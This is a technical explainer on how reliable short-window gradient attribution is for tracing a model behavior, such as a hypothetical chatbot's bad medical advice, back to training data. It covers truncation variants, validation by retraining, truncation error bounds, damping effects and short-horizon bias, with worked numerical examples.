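# How reliable is short-window gradient attribution for tracing harmful model behaviors to training data?

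## What is short-window gradient attribution, and why would an auditor use it?

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to something a machine-learning model does. Gradient attribution methods do this by differentiating through the updates that produced the model, which avoids retraining it with each example left out. Differentiating through a whole training run takes a lot of storage and often breaks down numerically, which is why many methods are short-window, meaning that they cover a limited number of steps or work from a single saved copy of the model.

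An auditor could use short-window gradient attribution to look for the training data behind a harmful behavior. Suppose an auditor is testing a health chatbot and finds that it sometimes tells users to stop taking their prescribed medicine. The developer provides the training data, the code and a few checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters from different points in training. Reading the data won't show which documents caused the behavior, because there may be millions of them, and the ones that most resemble the bad answer may not be the ones that caused it. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about images, noting that two pictures can look alike without one having much influence on how a model handles the other.

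The auditor first has to turn the behavior into a number, called the query. A common choice is the model's loss on the harmful response, which is low when the model gives that response a high probability. The auditor can then ask what the query would have been if a given training example had never been in the data.

In principle, the auditor could measure the example's effect directly by deleting it and retraining the model. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) calls this computationally demanding even for about 100 examples, since each one needs its own training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 152 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, on about 5.9 million blocks of text (91,553 steps of 64 blocks, with 512 tokens per block). If each retraining took an hour, testing every block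 this way, one run at a time, would take close to 670 years.

Randomness also makes the counterfactual ambiguous. Two training runs on identical data can produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the data differ. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore distinguishes the average behavior of a newly trained model from the behavior of one specific model, trained with the same starting parameters and data order but without the example. An auditor of a deployed model usually cares about that specific model.

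### From one training update to a score

Most gradient attribution starts from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training procedure. At step $t$, SGD takes a small batch of examples $B_t$, computes the gradient of the loss on each one, and moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Removing one example, $z^*$, from this batch removes its contribution to the update, so the resulting parameters shift slightly, by $\eta_t\nabla\ell(z^*;\theta_t)$.

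From there on, the actual run and the altered run use the same batches in the same order. Their parameters differ a little, though, so their gradients differ too. To a first approximation the difference in gradients is the displacement multiplied by the Hessian $H_k$, the matrix that describes how the loss on batch $k$ curves. Each later step therefore multiplies the displacement by $(I-\eta_kH_k)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. After $T$ steps, the gradient of the query $q$ converts whatever displacement remains into a predicted change in the query:

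$$s_t(z^*)=\eta_t\,\nabla q(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\right]\nabla\ell(z^*;\theta_t)$$

The factors for later steps are further to the left. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the direction in which the example pushed the parameters. The product in the middle shows how the rest of training changed that push. The query's gradient picks out the part of what remains that matters for the behavior, and the learning rate scales the result. Hara and colleagues introduced this scoring method. When an example appears in several epochs (full passes through the data), they add up its scores from each appearance.

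With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the query's value. If the query is the loss on the harmful response, the examples with large positive scores are the suspects, because the response would be less likely without them. Lee and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which a positive score marks a block whose removal lowers the loss. An auditor who confuses the two will blame data that made the harmful response less likely.

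Most of the difficulty is in the product. Along a single direction in parameter space with curvature $h$, each factor is $1-\eta h$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, each later step halves the displacement in a steep direction with $h=5$, and ten steps cut it to about a thousandth. In a flat direction with $h=0.01$, each step keeps 99.9 percent of the displacement, and more than a third is left after a thousand steps. Where the curvature is negative, the factor exceeds 1 and the displacement grows. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, also describe training as soon wiping out a change along steep directions and retaining it along flat ones.

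A document's influence score can also vary considerably depending on when the document appears in training and what data follows it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a document about quantum computing that appears early in training. Its influence on the final model lasts if few later documents cover the same subject, but ends up small if many do, because the model could have learned the same thing from them.

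Using the score involves two approximations. First, the score is a slope that describes the effect of giving the example slightly less weight, so using it to predict the effect of full removal assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the weight removed. Second, the formula assumes plain SGD, while modern models mostly train with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Removing an example changes both averages as well as the parameters. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the calculation that tracks all three changes through training.

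Influence functions, an older method from statistics, avoid the training run entirely. They assume that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss, at parameters $\theta^*$, and estimate how that minimum would shift if the example had less weight:

$$\nabla q(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the whole training loss. The method uses only the final model, which is convenient, but Wang and colleagues point out that two copies of a document then get the same score regardless of when they appeared in training. Bae and colleagues add that the method cannot separate one stage of training from another. This is a serious gap for an auditor who wants to know whether pretraining or fine-tuning caused a harmful behavior.

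The unrolled formula, which comes from treating the updates as one long computation and differentiating through it, does keep track of timing, but it needs the parameters from every step. For the 152-million-parameter run above, at four bytes per parameter, storing them takes about 56 terabytes, not counting optimizer state. A stretch of 100 steps takes about 61 gigabytes. Some methods compute the exact derivative for an entire run, called the metagradient, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that this takes close to the same amount of compute as training itself. These methods still have to retrace the run, which an outside auditor can't do with three checkpoints and no record of the data order.

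### Four shortcuts that go by the name of truncation

"Truncation" can refer to at least four ways of shortening the calculation, and the resulting scores estimate different things. In a hypothetical fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps, the health chatbot trains on one piece of bad advice once, at step 400.

An auditor could start at the final model and follow the gradient backward through only the last $K$ steps. With $K=100$, this covers the final tenth of the run. Every example in those steps is scored with the full formula, including all of its later factors. The advice from step 400 gets no score, which is easy to misread as a score of zero. Hara and colleagues used this shortcut on image classifiers trained for 20 epochs, going back through only the last epoch. To check the suspect examples, they retrained on everything for 19 epochs and left those examples out of the twentieth. This matches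 the counterfactual behind the score, in which the example is absent from the last $K$ steps but present in all the earlier ones. Bae and colleagues object that such a method can't analyze the removal of data from the beginning of training, which is a strong objection for audits of models with several training stages.

The look-ahead score of Deng and colleagues also uses a $K$, but counts it forward from the step where the example enters training. With $K=50$, the advice from step 400 is scored for its effect at around step 450. The score estimates how the query would differ on that intermediate model if this one update had left the example out. Deng and colleagues designed it for selecting data during training, when a developer wants to know which candidates will help soon. Since the later model does not exist yet, they use the query's gradient at the current parameters. Setting $K=0$ gives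 the immediate effect, and a $K$ that reaches step 1,000 carries the displacement to the end of training. The near-term effect may be enough for selecting data, but an auditor has to explain the finished model, which trained for another 550 steps after step 450.

Lee and colleagues load a checkpoint, train for a short window of 100 more steps, and estimate how leaving a block out of those steps would change the query result at the end. The full product includes every step from the disturbance to the measurement. The counterfactual is conditional on the checkpoint. In the invented run, attribution over steps 350 to 450 would give the bad advice a score that takes as given everything the model had learned by step 350.

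These 100-step windows were branches off the original run. They used blocks that the run had not yet reached, in batches of 512 instead of 64, with a constant learning rate instead of a declining one. The scores apply to those branches, so to draw conclusions about the original run, an auditor has to replay its actual batches, starting from the optimizer state the run had at the time.

The crudest shortcut drops the product altogether. Replacing every $(I-\eta_kH_k)$ with $I$, and taking both gradients at the same checkpoint, leaves

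$$\eta\,\nabla q(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

This score is the gradient dot product. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a positive value means an update on the example will reduce the query loss, and a negative value means it will increase it. The score reflects only the immediate effect that one update on the example would have at this checkpoint, not later training.

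TracIn, the best-known method of this type, adds up such dot products over several checkpoints, weighting each by the learning rate. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an idealized version that trains on one example at a time and credits each example with the fall in the query loss during its own updates, so the credits add up exactly to the total fall over training. TracIn was not designed to predict the effect of removing examples. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) contrasts TracIn, which treats the training set as fixed and follows the model through time, with methods that define influence by changes to the training set. With a single checkpoint, TracIn reduces to the plain dot product, which *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists as Grad-Dot.

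The dot product can estimate the effect of a single update very well. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues compared the first-order estimate for each update with the actual change in loss and found a correlation of 0.978. This comparison covers only the immediate effect of each update, so it doesn't show how much of the change remains after a thousand more.

(With influence functions, truncation has yet another meaning. Some implementations approximate $H^{-1}$ by a long series and stop early. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping early mainly damages the flat directions.)

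### Checking scores by retraining

An attribution score predicts the effect of removing a training example, so the direct way to check it is to remove data, retrain the model and measure the change. Testers remove random groups of examples because removing a single example has a tiny effect and every check requires a training run. The predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' scores. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects, averaged over queries. It is 1 when the predictions put the groups in exactly the right order and around 0 when they do no better than chance.

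Here is an invented case with five removed subsets, where the query is the loss on the harmful response.

| Removed subset | Predicted change | Rank | Observed change | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | 1 | +0.04 | 1 |
| B | +0.06 | 2 | +0.01 | 3 |
| C | +0.03 | 3 | +0.02 | 2 |
| D | −0.01 | 4 | −0.01 | 4 |
| E | −0.05 | 5 | −0.02 | 5 |

The predicted ranking swaps B and C but is otherwise correct. Spearman's formula is $1-6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks and $n$ is the number of subsets. Two subsets are each off by one place, so the result is $1-12/120=0.9$.

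The score is high even though the prediction for B was six times too large, because the LDS depends only on the order of the predictions. Multiplying every prediction by a thousand would leave it at 0.9. Five subsets are also too few. Five of the 120 possible orderings score 0.9 or better, so random guessing would do as well about 4 percent of the time. For a serious test, Park and colleagues recommend between 100 and 500 trained models, and Lee and colleagues used 48 removed subsets per window with eight queries each.

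Random subsets have another drawback for an auditor, who will want to act on the highest-scoring examples. A random 1 percent of the data mixes helpful, harmful and irrelevant examples, and a method could rank such mixtures well but still be wrong about the examples with the most extreme scores. Bae and colleagues also run a test closer to what an auditor does. They remove the highest-scoring examples for a correctly classified test item, retrain, and check whether the model now misclassifies the item.

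What an LDS confirms also depends on where the retraining begins, so two papers can both report 0.9 and have confirmed different counterfactuals. Park and colleagues train each model from scratch, which tests predictions about a new model. Lee and colleagues retrain from the checkpoint at the start of the window, which tests predictions about the model at the end of that window. Their scores ranged from near chance to almost perfect, depending in part on how many steps they covered.

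### What an audit might claim

In the example of the chatbot and the bad advice at step 400, a 100-step window might give the document a high score. The auditor could then write three quite different sentences in the report.

The most modest claim is that this document changed the query measurement within this window. A window score supports that directly, and retraining from the same checkpoint without the document, or without groups of documents that include it, can confirm it. The claim is narrow but can be useful, for instance in deciding which documents a person should read first. It leaves open whether the effect lasted, since later training may have erased or enlarged it.

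A stronger claim is that removing the document would have changed the final model. To support it, the auditor has to carry the displacement through to step 1,000, or retrain from step 400 to the end. Even then, Garima and colleagues argue that removal is a poor test when the data contains copies or near copies, because deleting one copy is likely to change nothing even if the copies together matter a great deal. If a thousand documents give the same bad advice, the claim may be true of the group even though it is false of each document. Adding up their scores does not necessarily give the group's effect, because each score is a slope calculated with the other 999 documents present, and the sum can fall well short of the effect of deleting all thousand at once. To measure that effect, the auditor would have to remove the whole group and retrain.

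The auditor's client probably wants to be told that the behavior originated in the fine-tuning document, but neither a window score nor a removal test can establish this alone. The chatbot may have picked up its hostility to prescription drugs from forum posts during pretraining, and the fine-tuning document may only have brought it out in answers to patients. The document would then score highly in the window, while the forum posts would get no score because their effect is already part of the checkpoint. Removing the document might even make the final model safer, although the behavior came from the forum posts. To defend the claim, an auditor would need evidence from before the window, such as a measurement of the query at earlier checkpoints, and ideally a comparison with a model pretrained without the posts and then fine-tuned in the same way.

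## How much is lost when the gradient is followed for only a few steps?

Researchers have studied this question in detail in bilevel optimization, where one optimization is nested inside another. *Beyond backpropagation* (Zucchet and Sacramento, 2022) traces the idea to 1930s work on games between a leader and a follower. In machine learning, the inner optimization trains a model under certain settings, and the outer one adjusts those settings so that the trained model does well on some other measure. The settings might be a learning rate or a penalty on large parameters, but they can also be a weight for each training example.

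Writing $\lambda$ for the settings, $g$ for the training loss and $q$ for the outer measure, the problem is

$$\min_\lambda\; q(\theta_T)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta_t,\lambda)$$

If $\lambda$ holds one weight per training example and $q$ is an auditor's query, the derivative of $q$ with respect to $\lambda$ gives every example's attribution score with the sign flipped. This derivative is called the hypergradient in bilevel optimization. An optimizer recomputes it each time it updates $\lambda$ and retrains the model, but an auditor computes it once and reads the scores from it, so errors in it are much more serious for the auditor.

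The hypergradient is a sum with one term for each update:

$$\frac{dq}{d\lambda}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}B_t\,A_{t+1}\cdots A_T\,\nabla q(\theta_T)$$

$B_t$ is the direct effect of the weights on update $t$. Each $A$ is the factor $(I-\eta H)$ from the unrolled formula, which carries that effect through one later step. $K$-step truncated backpropagation keeps only the last $K$ terms, as does an attribution that goes back $K$ steps from the final model. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) bounds the size of the dropped terms.

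### The bound depends on the flattest direction

Any effect of an early update has to pass through the last $K$ steps to reach the final model, so every dropped term contains the last $K$ factors. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of at least $\alpha$ in every direction and at every point, a condition called global strong convexity. If the learning rate is also small enough to avoid overshooting, each factor shrinks a displacement to at most $1-\eta\alpha$ of its size, and $K$ of them shrink it to at most $(1-\eta\alpha)^K$. The combined effect of all the earlier updates is a geometric series that adds up to at most $1/(\eta\alpha)$. This gives

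$$\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{(1-\eta\alpha)^K}{\eta\alpha}\;\|\nabla q\|\;M$$

where $M$ is the largest direct effect $\|B_t\|$ among the dropped updates. (Shaban and colleagues write $\gamma$ for the learning rate, so the fraction in their paper is $(1-\gamma\alpha)^K/(\gamma\alpha)$.)

The error bound falls exponentially as $K$ grows, but it can fall too slowly to help short windows because the rate depends on $\alpha$, the smallest curvature anywhere. With a learning rate of 0.1, reducing the bound to 1 percent of its starting value takes 44 steps if $\alpha=1$ and about 46,000 steps if $\alpha=0.001$.

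The bound can be even worse for neural networks. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, point out that when a model has more parameters than it needs to fit its data, the Hessian is singular, meaning that the loss is flat in some directions. Then $\alpha$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Penalizing the squared size of the parameters helps because it adds the same amount of curvature in every direction. Shaban and colleagues tested this on recognizing handwritten characters from one example each, and found that the relative error of the truncated gradient fell exponentially with $K$ only when they used the penalty.

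Neural network training is not convex either, so Shaban and colleagues also give a local version of the bound. It requires a curvature of at least $\alpha$ only around the parameter values that the last $K$ steps pass through. Before that the loss may curve downward, and then a factor $(I-\eta H)$ can enlarge a displacement. With the learning rates that the theorem allows, the worst case is a doubling at every step. Adding up these doublings gives

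$$\text{error}\;\le\;2^{\,T-K+1}(1-\eta\alpha)^K\;\|\nabla q\|\;M$$

For a run of 1,000 steps and a window of 100, the first factor is $2^{901}$, or about $10^{271}$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $\alpha=1$, the second factor is about 0.00003, which is far too small a reduction to offset the first. The window would have to cover 869 of the 1,000 steps for the product to fall below 1. With $\alpha=0.001$, the product is still 1.8 even at $K=1{,}000$. Each extra step at the beginning of the run doubles the bound.

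So the local guarantee is useless for long runs, and an auditor who wants to justify a short window on a neural network needs measurements instead of this theorem. The actual error need not be anywhere near $10^{271}$, since no realistic run doubles a displacement at every step, although milder repeated growth is what makes gradients through long runs explode.

### Good enough to optimize with

Truncated gradients have worked well in practice, and Shaban and colleagues partly explain why. They prove that under certain conditions even a one-step gradient points less than 90 degrees away from the exact hypergradient. An optimizer that takes small steps in such a direction keeps improving, and they show that it ends at a stationary point, where the exact hypergradient is zero.

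One of the conditions is that any direct dependence of the outer objective on the settings must not interfere too strongly with its dependence through training. They prove that if this condition fails, truncation can prevent the optimizer from ever converging to a stationary point. Their counterexample has one parameter $\theta$ and one setting $\lambda$. Training minimizes $\tfrac12(\theta-\lambda)^2$, so a long run ends at $\theta=\lambda$. The outer objective is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ plus a term that depends directly on $\lambda$, such as $\tfrac12(\lambda-1)^2$.

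The exact derivative is $\lambda+(\lambda-1)$, which is zero at $\lambda=0.5$. The first term is the effect of $\lambda$ through training, and the second is its direct effect. Following the gradient through only $K$ steps multiplies the first term by $1-(1-\eta)^K$ and leaves the second unchanged. With a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$, the truncated derivative is zero at $\lambda=0.91$ for $K=1$ and at $\lambda=0.61$ for $K=10$. The optimizer converges to these wrong values, and running it for longer doesn't help.

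Attribution doesn't have this problem, because a query on the trained model depends on the example weights only through training. But it usually fails another condition of the convergence theorem, which requires the matrix $B_t$ to have full column rank. This is impossible when there are fewer examples than parameters.

Even if every condition held, the guarantee would be much weaker than an auditor needs. Suppose the exact scores of three documents are 5, 1 and 1, and the truncated scores are 1, 2 and −1. As vectors, the two lists are less than 90 degrees apart (their dot product is 6), so an optimizer could make progress with the truncated scores. But an auditor using them would blame the second document instead of the first and get the sign of the third wrong.

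This difference matters when interpreting the experiments. The experiment closest to an audit is data hypercleaning, in which Shaban and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 5,000 images of handwritten digits after corrupting half of the labels. Each example had a weight, and the outer objective was the loss on correctly labeled images. They trained for 100 steps, updated the example weights using the truncated hypergradient, and repeated this 1,000 times. They counted an example as detected as mislabeled if its weight ended up below about 0.05.

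When the gradient was followed for one step ($K=1$), the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) for detecting examples with corrupted labels was 0.85. With $K=5$ it was 0.89, and with the exact gradient through all 100 steps it was 0.88. Accuracy on new images was 87.5, 88.1 and 88.3 percent respectively. Using five steps detected the corrupted labels as well as using all 100, and ran about twice as fast.

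This is encouraging, but the optimizer made 1,000 updates, so later hypergradients could correct errors in earlier ones. If the first gave a good example too low a weight, a later one could raise it again. An auditor has only the first set of scores, and the final F1 score doesn't show how many corrupted labels that set would have identified. The conditions also favored the theory, because the classifier was linear and a penalty made the loss strongly convex. Even so, when the optimizer used truncated hypergradients, the exact hypergradient leveled off above zero, at a size that shrank only slowly as $K$ increased.

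Results on other tasks were similar. On many related image classification tasks from the CIFAR-100 dataset, one-step gradients gave 34.4 percent accuracy and exact gradients gave 34.7 percent, a difference within the noise. Yet the one-step gradient sometimes pointed more than 90 degrees away from the exact one during the run, so good final accuracy is poor evidence that the individual gradients were accurate. On the handwritten characters, where each inner run lasted 50 steps, accuracy after 5,000 outer updates was 95.6 percent with $K=1$, 96.3 percent with $K=10$ and 95.8 percent with the exact gradient. Each update with the exact gradient took more than five times as long as with $K=1$. Shortening the inner run itself to a single step, which introduces short-horizon bias, did worse than truncating the gradient of a 50-step run.

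*DRILL* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares short-window gradients directly with exact ones. It trains a world model, a network that generates imagined video in which a robot-control policy can train, and adjusts that model to make the policy better after an update. This requires a derivative through the policy's update, which the method follows through only two steps of a 50-step imagined trajectory. The comparison uses two small test cases where the exact derivative was feasible to compute: a 10-by-10 grid with a world model of about 5,000 parameters, and a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks with a world model of about 100,000.

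At $K=2$, the cosine similarity between the truncated and exact derivatives was 0.74 on the grid and 0.71 on the manipulation tasks, which correspond to angles of about 42 and 45 degrees. That was enough for training, since going from two steps to three in the full-scale system improved the success rate by at most one percentage point. It would be a mediocre result for attribution. If the entries were scores that averaged zero, 0.71 would also be the correlation between the truncated and exact scores, and the truncated scores would account for only about half of the variance in the exact ones.

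Kang and colleagues also prove a convergence bound, assuming that the truncation bias shrinks by a constant factor with each additional step. With their conservative estimates of the constants, the truncation term at $K=2$ is about 0.79, compared with about 0.007 for random noise, and it is still larger than the noise term at $K=10$. They call the bound loose in this regime and chose $K=2$ based on experiments.

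The assumption looks doubtful in their data. They estimate that the bias shrinks to 0.64 of its size per step on the grid and 0.73 on the manipulation tasks. At those rates, three more steps should have left between a quarter and two fifths of the bias and pushed the cosine above 0.9, but going as far as $K=5$ raised the cosine by less than 0.07. Their $K$ counts steps of an imagined trajectory instead of training updates, so the numbers don't transfer to training windows. The comparison still shows why a decay rate has to be checked against exact gradients before anyone relies on it.

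### How a short horizon loses flat directions

An auditor has to consider both the size of the error and the fact that truncation favors some kinds of influence over others. This bias is easiest to see when training has settled at a minimum, so the Hessian $H$ no longer changes, and an example takes part in every update.

Giving the example slightly more weight then adds the same small push to the parameters at every step. The latest push arrives at full strength, the one before has passed through one factor $(I-\eta H)$, the one before that through two, and so on. Over $K$ steps the pushes add up to the example's gradient (with a minus sign) multiplied by

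$$\eta\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta H)^j$$

This is the beginning of a Neumann series, the matrix version of the rule that $1+r+r^2+\cdots$ equals $1/(1-r)$. With $I-\eta H$ in place of $r$, the infinite sum multiplied by $\eta$ equals $H^{-1}$, provided the learning rate is small enough for the series to converge and the loss is not completely flat in any direction. So unrolling forever at a minimum of the loss reproduces the influence function, and unrolling $K$ steps gives the first $K$ terms of the series for the inverse Hessian. Shaban and colleagues prove a version of this, and Vicol and colleagues credit the $K$-step equivalence to earlier work by Lorraine and others. Zucchet and Sacramento note that keeping only one term, with a step size of 1, replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves the gradient dot product.

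Along a single direction with curvature $h$, the full response to a constant push is $1/h$. The $K$-step response is

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}$$

Vicol and colleagues use a result from the literature on regularization to show what this does to the whole matrix:

$$\eta\sum_{j=0}^{K}(I-\eta H)^j\;\approx\;\left(H+\frac{1}{\eta K}I\right)^{-1}$$

Truncating at $K$ steps acts like damping, which means adding a constant to every curvature before inverting. Here the constant is $1/(\eta K)$. Where the curvature is much larger than this, the damping hardly changes the response. Where the curvature is much smaller, the response is roughly $\eta K$, whatever its true value.

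Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the window covers 100 steps, so the damping is 0.1. Document A pushes the parameters along a steep direction with curvature 1. Document B pushes equally hard along a flat direction with curvature 0.001. Both documents are present at every step, and the run is long enough to converge. The query is 100 times as sensitive to movement along the steep direction as along the flat one.

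| | Document A (steep) | Document B (flat) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 1 | 0.001 |
| Full response of the parameters | 1 | 1,000 |
| Response within 100 steps | 1.0 | 9.95 |
| Sensitivity of the query | 100 | 1 |
| True score | 100 | 1,000 |
| Score from the window | 100 | 9.95 |

The window captures nearly all of the steep response and about 1 percent of the flat one. As a result, the ranking reverses. In truth document B matters ten times as much as document A, but the window scores make A look ten times as important as B. (The damping formula gives responses of 0.91 and 9.90 instead of 1.0 and 9.95, so it is a good approximation here, especially in the flat direction.)

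Multiplying all the scores by a constant can't repair this, because the two documents need different corrections. Extending the window modestly wouldn't repair it either, because the window would have to cover about 1,054 steps before B overtook A, and about 23,000 to capture 90 percent of B's response. A short window also gives nearly equal scores to flat directions whose true responses differ greatly. If a third document pushed along a direction with curvature 0.0001, its true response would be 10,000, ten times B's, but a 100-step window would give it 9.995, almost the same as B's score.

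Vicol and colleagues also describe the damped calculation as giving the exact response of a model whose training loss includes a penalty for moving away from its current parameters. An auditor with a short window is in effect asking what would change if the example had less weight and the model had to stay close to where it is. In steep directions a small movement is enough to reach the new minimum, but in flat directions the minimum may be far away, and the penalty stops the model well short of it.

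Damping is useful because the damped Hessian always has an inverse, even when the Hessian itself doesn't. Some damping is unavoidable for large networks. But truncation sets the amount of damping as a side effect of the horizon, and an auditor may have chosen 100 steps only because they fit in memory.

If training has settled at a minimum, other methods can be more accurate than truncation for the same computation. Shaban and colleagues compare truncation with the conjugate gradient method, which solves for the inverse Hessian's effect directly. If the largest curvature is 1,000 times the smallest, as in the example above, the error rates after 100 iterations are about 0.90 for truncation at its largest safe learning rate and 0.04 for conjugate gradient.

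They caution that the second figure applies only at the minimum, and that the error is uncontrolled when the solution is approximate. Zucchet and Sacramento present a less pessimistic bound, in which the error grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum plus the error in solving for the inverse, but it also assumes strong convexity. Neither result covers a language model whose training stopped when the computing budget ran out.

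The equivalence between truncation and damping doesn't always hold. Vicol and colleagues state that for general losses, unrolling matches the Neumann series only when the parameters are at a stationary point. During actual training, the Hessian changes from step to step and some curvatures are negative, so $1/(\eta K)$ is a rough guide to which directions a window can capture, and an auditor shouldn't use it to correct the scores.

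Many documents in a language model's training data also appear only once, and a window at the end of training gives no score to those that came before it. This does little harm in steep directions, where later training erases their effect. But in flat directions, with the learning rate and curvature used above, 90 percent of a document's effect from 1,000 steps before the end remains, and the window misses all of it.

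### The curse of unrolling

But dropping early steps can also make a derivative more accurate, as Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) show in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*. They study iterative algorithms, such as gradient descent, that converge to a unique solution, and differentiate through all of the iterations to estimate how that solution depends on the settings. The error in this estimate can grow for many iterations before it starts to fall, even as the algorithm gets closer to the solution. This problem is called the curse of unrolling.

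The cause is that the early iterations happen far from the solution, where the curvature and the direct effect of the settings are different from their values at the solution. Each iteration contributes an error in proportion to its distance from the solution, and later iterations carry that error forward. If the algorithm shrinks its distance to the solution by a factor $\rho$ per iteration, the error of the derivative after $k$ iterations is at most

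$$\rho^k\,\dot e_0+k\,\rho^{k-1}\,\Gamma\,e_0$$

Here $\dot e_0$ is the initial error of the derivative, $e_0$ is the initial distance from the solution, and $\Gamma$ measures how quickly the curvature and the direct effects change. The first term shrinks at every iteration, while the second grows at first because of the factor $k$ and, with $\rho=0.99$, peaks at around 100 iterations. If the algorithm first runs for $T'$ iterations without differentiation, the second term is multiplied by $\rho^{T'}$, because differentiation begins much closer to the solution.

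Mehmood and colleagues tested this on least-squares problems with 2 to 40 unknowns, repeating each test 100 times. When convergence was slowest, dropping 80 percent of the derivative steps, the most they tried, worked best. When convergence was faster, the best share to drop was smaller, and with a deliberately small learning rate, truncation did not help.

These tests held the total amount of computation fixed. A derivative step takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary one, so dropping one allowed three more iterations of the algorithm. In the worked example, the algorithm goes from 500 iterations, all differentiated, to 800 iterations with only the last 400 differentiated. Part of the improvement therefore comes from running the algorithm for longer. An auditor can't extend the run in this way, because the model under audit has already finished training.

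The more basic difference is that the two papers measure error against different targets. Mehmood and colleagues measure the distance from the derivative of the converged solution, the point the algorithm would reach if it ran forever. That target suits someone choosing settings, who cares about the solution and treats the path to it as a computational detail. An auditor asks about the actual run, with its actual number of steps, so the correct derivative is by definition the one through all the steps, including the early ones that were far from any solution. Shaban and colleagues also define their target as the output of the algorithm as it actually ran. Truncation can therefore only introduce error in their analysis, while in that of Mehmood and colleagues it can reduce error.

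The two targets can even disagree about which document matters more. In the example of documents A and B, B's true score of 1,000 assumed that the run was long enough to converge. If training stopped after 1,000 steps, the response in the flat direction would have reached only about 95, and that would be B's score for the actual run. A would still score 100, slightly more than B. An auditor who used the converged solution would name B as the main cause, although for this model it was A. The 100-step window ranks A first, but it gives B a score of 9.95, about a tenth of its effect on the actual run and a hundredth of its effect at convergence.

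## What goes wrong when an effect is measured too early?

Truncated backpropagation measures an example's effect at the end of training, but backpropagates through fewer training steps. The look-ahead score and the gradient dot product instead estimate how an update on an example changes the model's behavior on the query soon afterwards. If this early effect differs from the final one, an auditor will misjudge the example's effect on the final model, even if the derivative is exact.

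*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) calls this error short-horizon bias and studies it in meta-optimization, which uses one optimizer to choose the settings of another, such as its learning rate. Tuning a learning rate for a long run can mean repeating the run thousands of times, so researchers often tune it to minimize the loss after about 100 steps and hope the result also suits longer runs.

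### Why a small learning rate wins early and loses late

Wu and colleagues explain the bias with a noisy quadratic, a simple model of training on small batches. In each direction the true loss is a parabola with curvature $h$. At every step the optimizer sees a parabola with the right curvature but with its minimum shifted at random, with variance $\sigma^2$. If $A_t$ is the expected squared distance from the true minimum at step $t$, plain SGD with learning rate $\eta$ gives

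$$A_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)^2A_t+(\eta h\sigma)^2$$

The first term is progress toward the minimum, and the second is noise that the step adds. In a steep direction, the parameter soon gets close to the minimum and then bounces around it at a distance that depends on the learning rate. Lowering the rate damps the bouncing, so the loss falls at once. In a flat direction, the parameter is still far from its minimum and a lower rate slows it further, but the effect of this slowdown on the loss takes many steps to show.

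Suppose a model has one steep direction with $h=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, and one flat direction with $h=0.01$ and no noise. The loss in each direction starts 0.5 above its minimum. One run uses a learning rate of 1 for 200 steps and then 0.1 for 20 more, while the other uses 0.1 throughout. The table gives the sum of the two losses.

| | Rate 1, then 0.1 | Rate 0.1 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 steps | 0.500 + 0.409 = 0.909 | 0.084 + 0.490 = 0.574 |
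| After 200 steps | 0.500 + 0.009 = 0.509 | 0.026 + 0.335 = 0.361 |
| After 220 steps | 0.033 + 0.009 = 0.042 | 0.026 + 0.322 = 0.348 |

With the small learning rate, the loss is lower for all of the first 200 steps but ends up eight times as high as with the large rate. The large rate makes progress in the flat direction from the start, but noise in the steep direction hides that progress until the rate comes down.

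Wu and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. At every step, a greedy schedule chose the learning rate and momentum (the share of the previous update that carries over into the next) that minimized the loss one step later. It finished with an expected loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best fixed settings. A schedule that they optimized for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate.

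Greedy choices are sometimes optimal, though. With only one direction, Wu and colleagues prove that the best learning rate for the next step is also the best for the end of the run. This rate is $\eta=A/(h(A+\sigma^2))$, and it shrinks $A$ according to

$$\frac{1}{A_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{A_t}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

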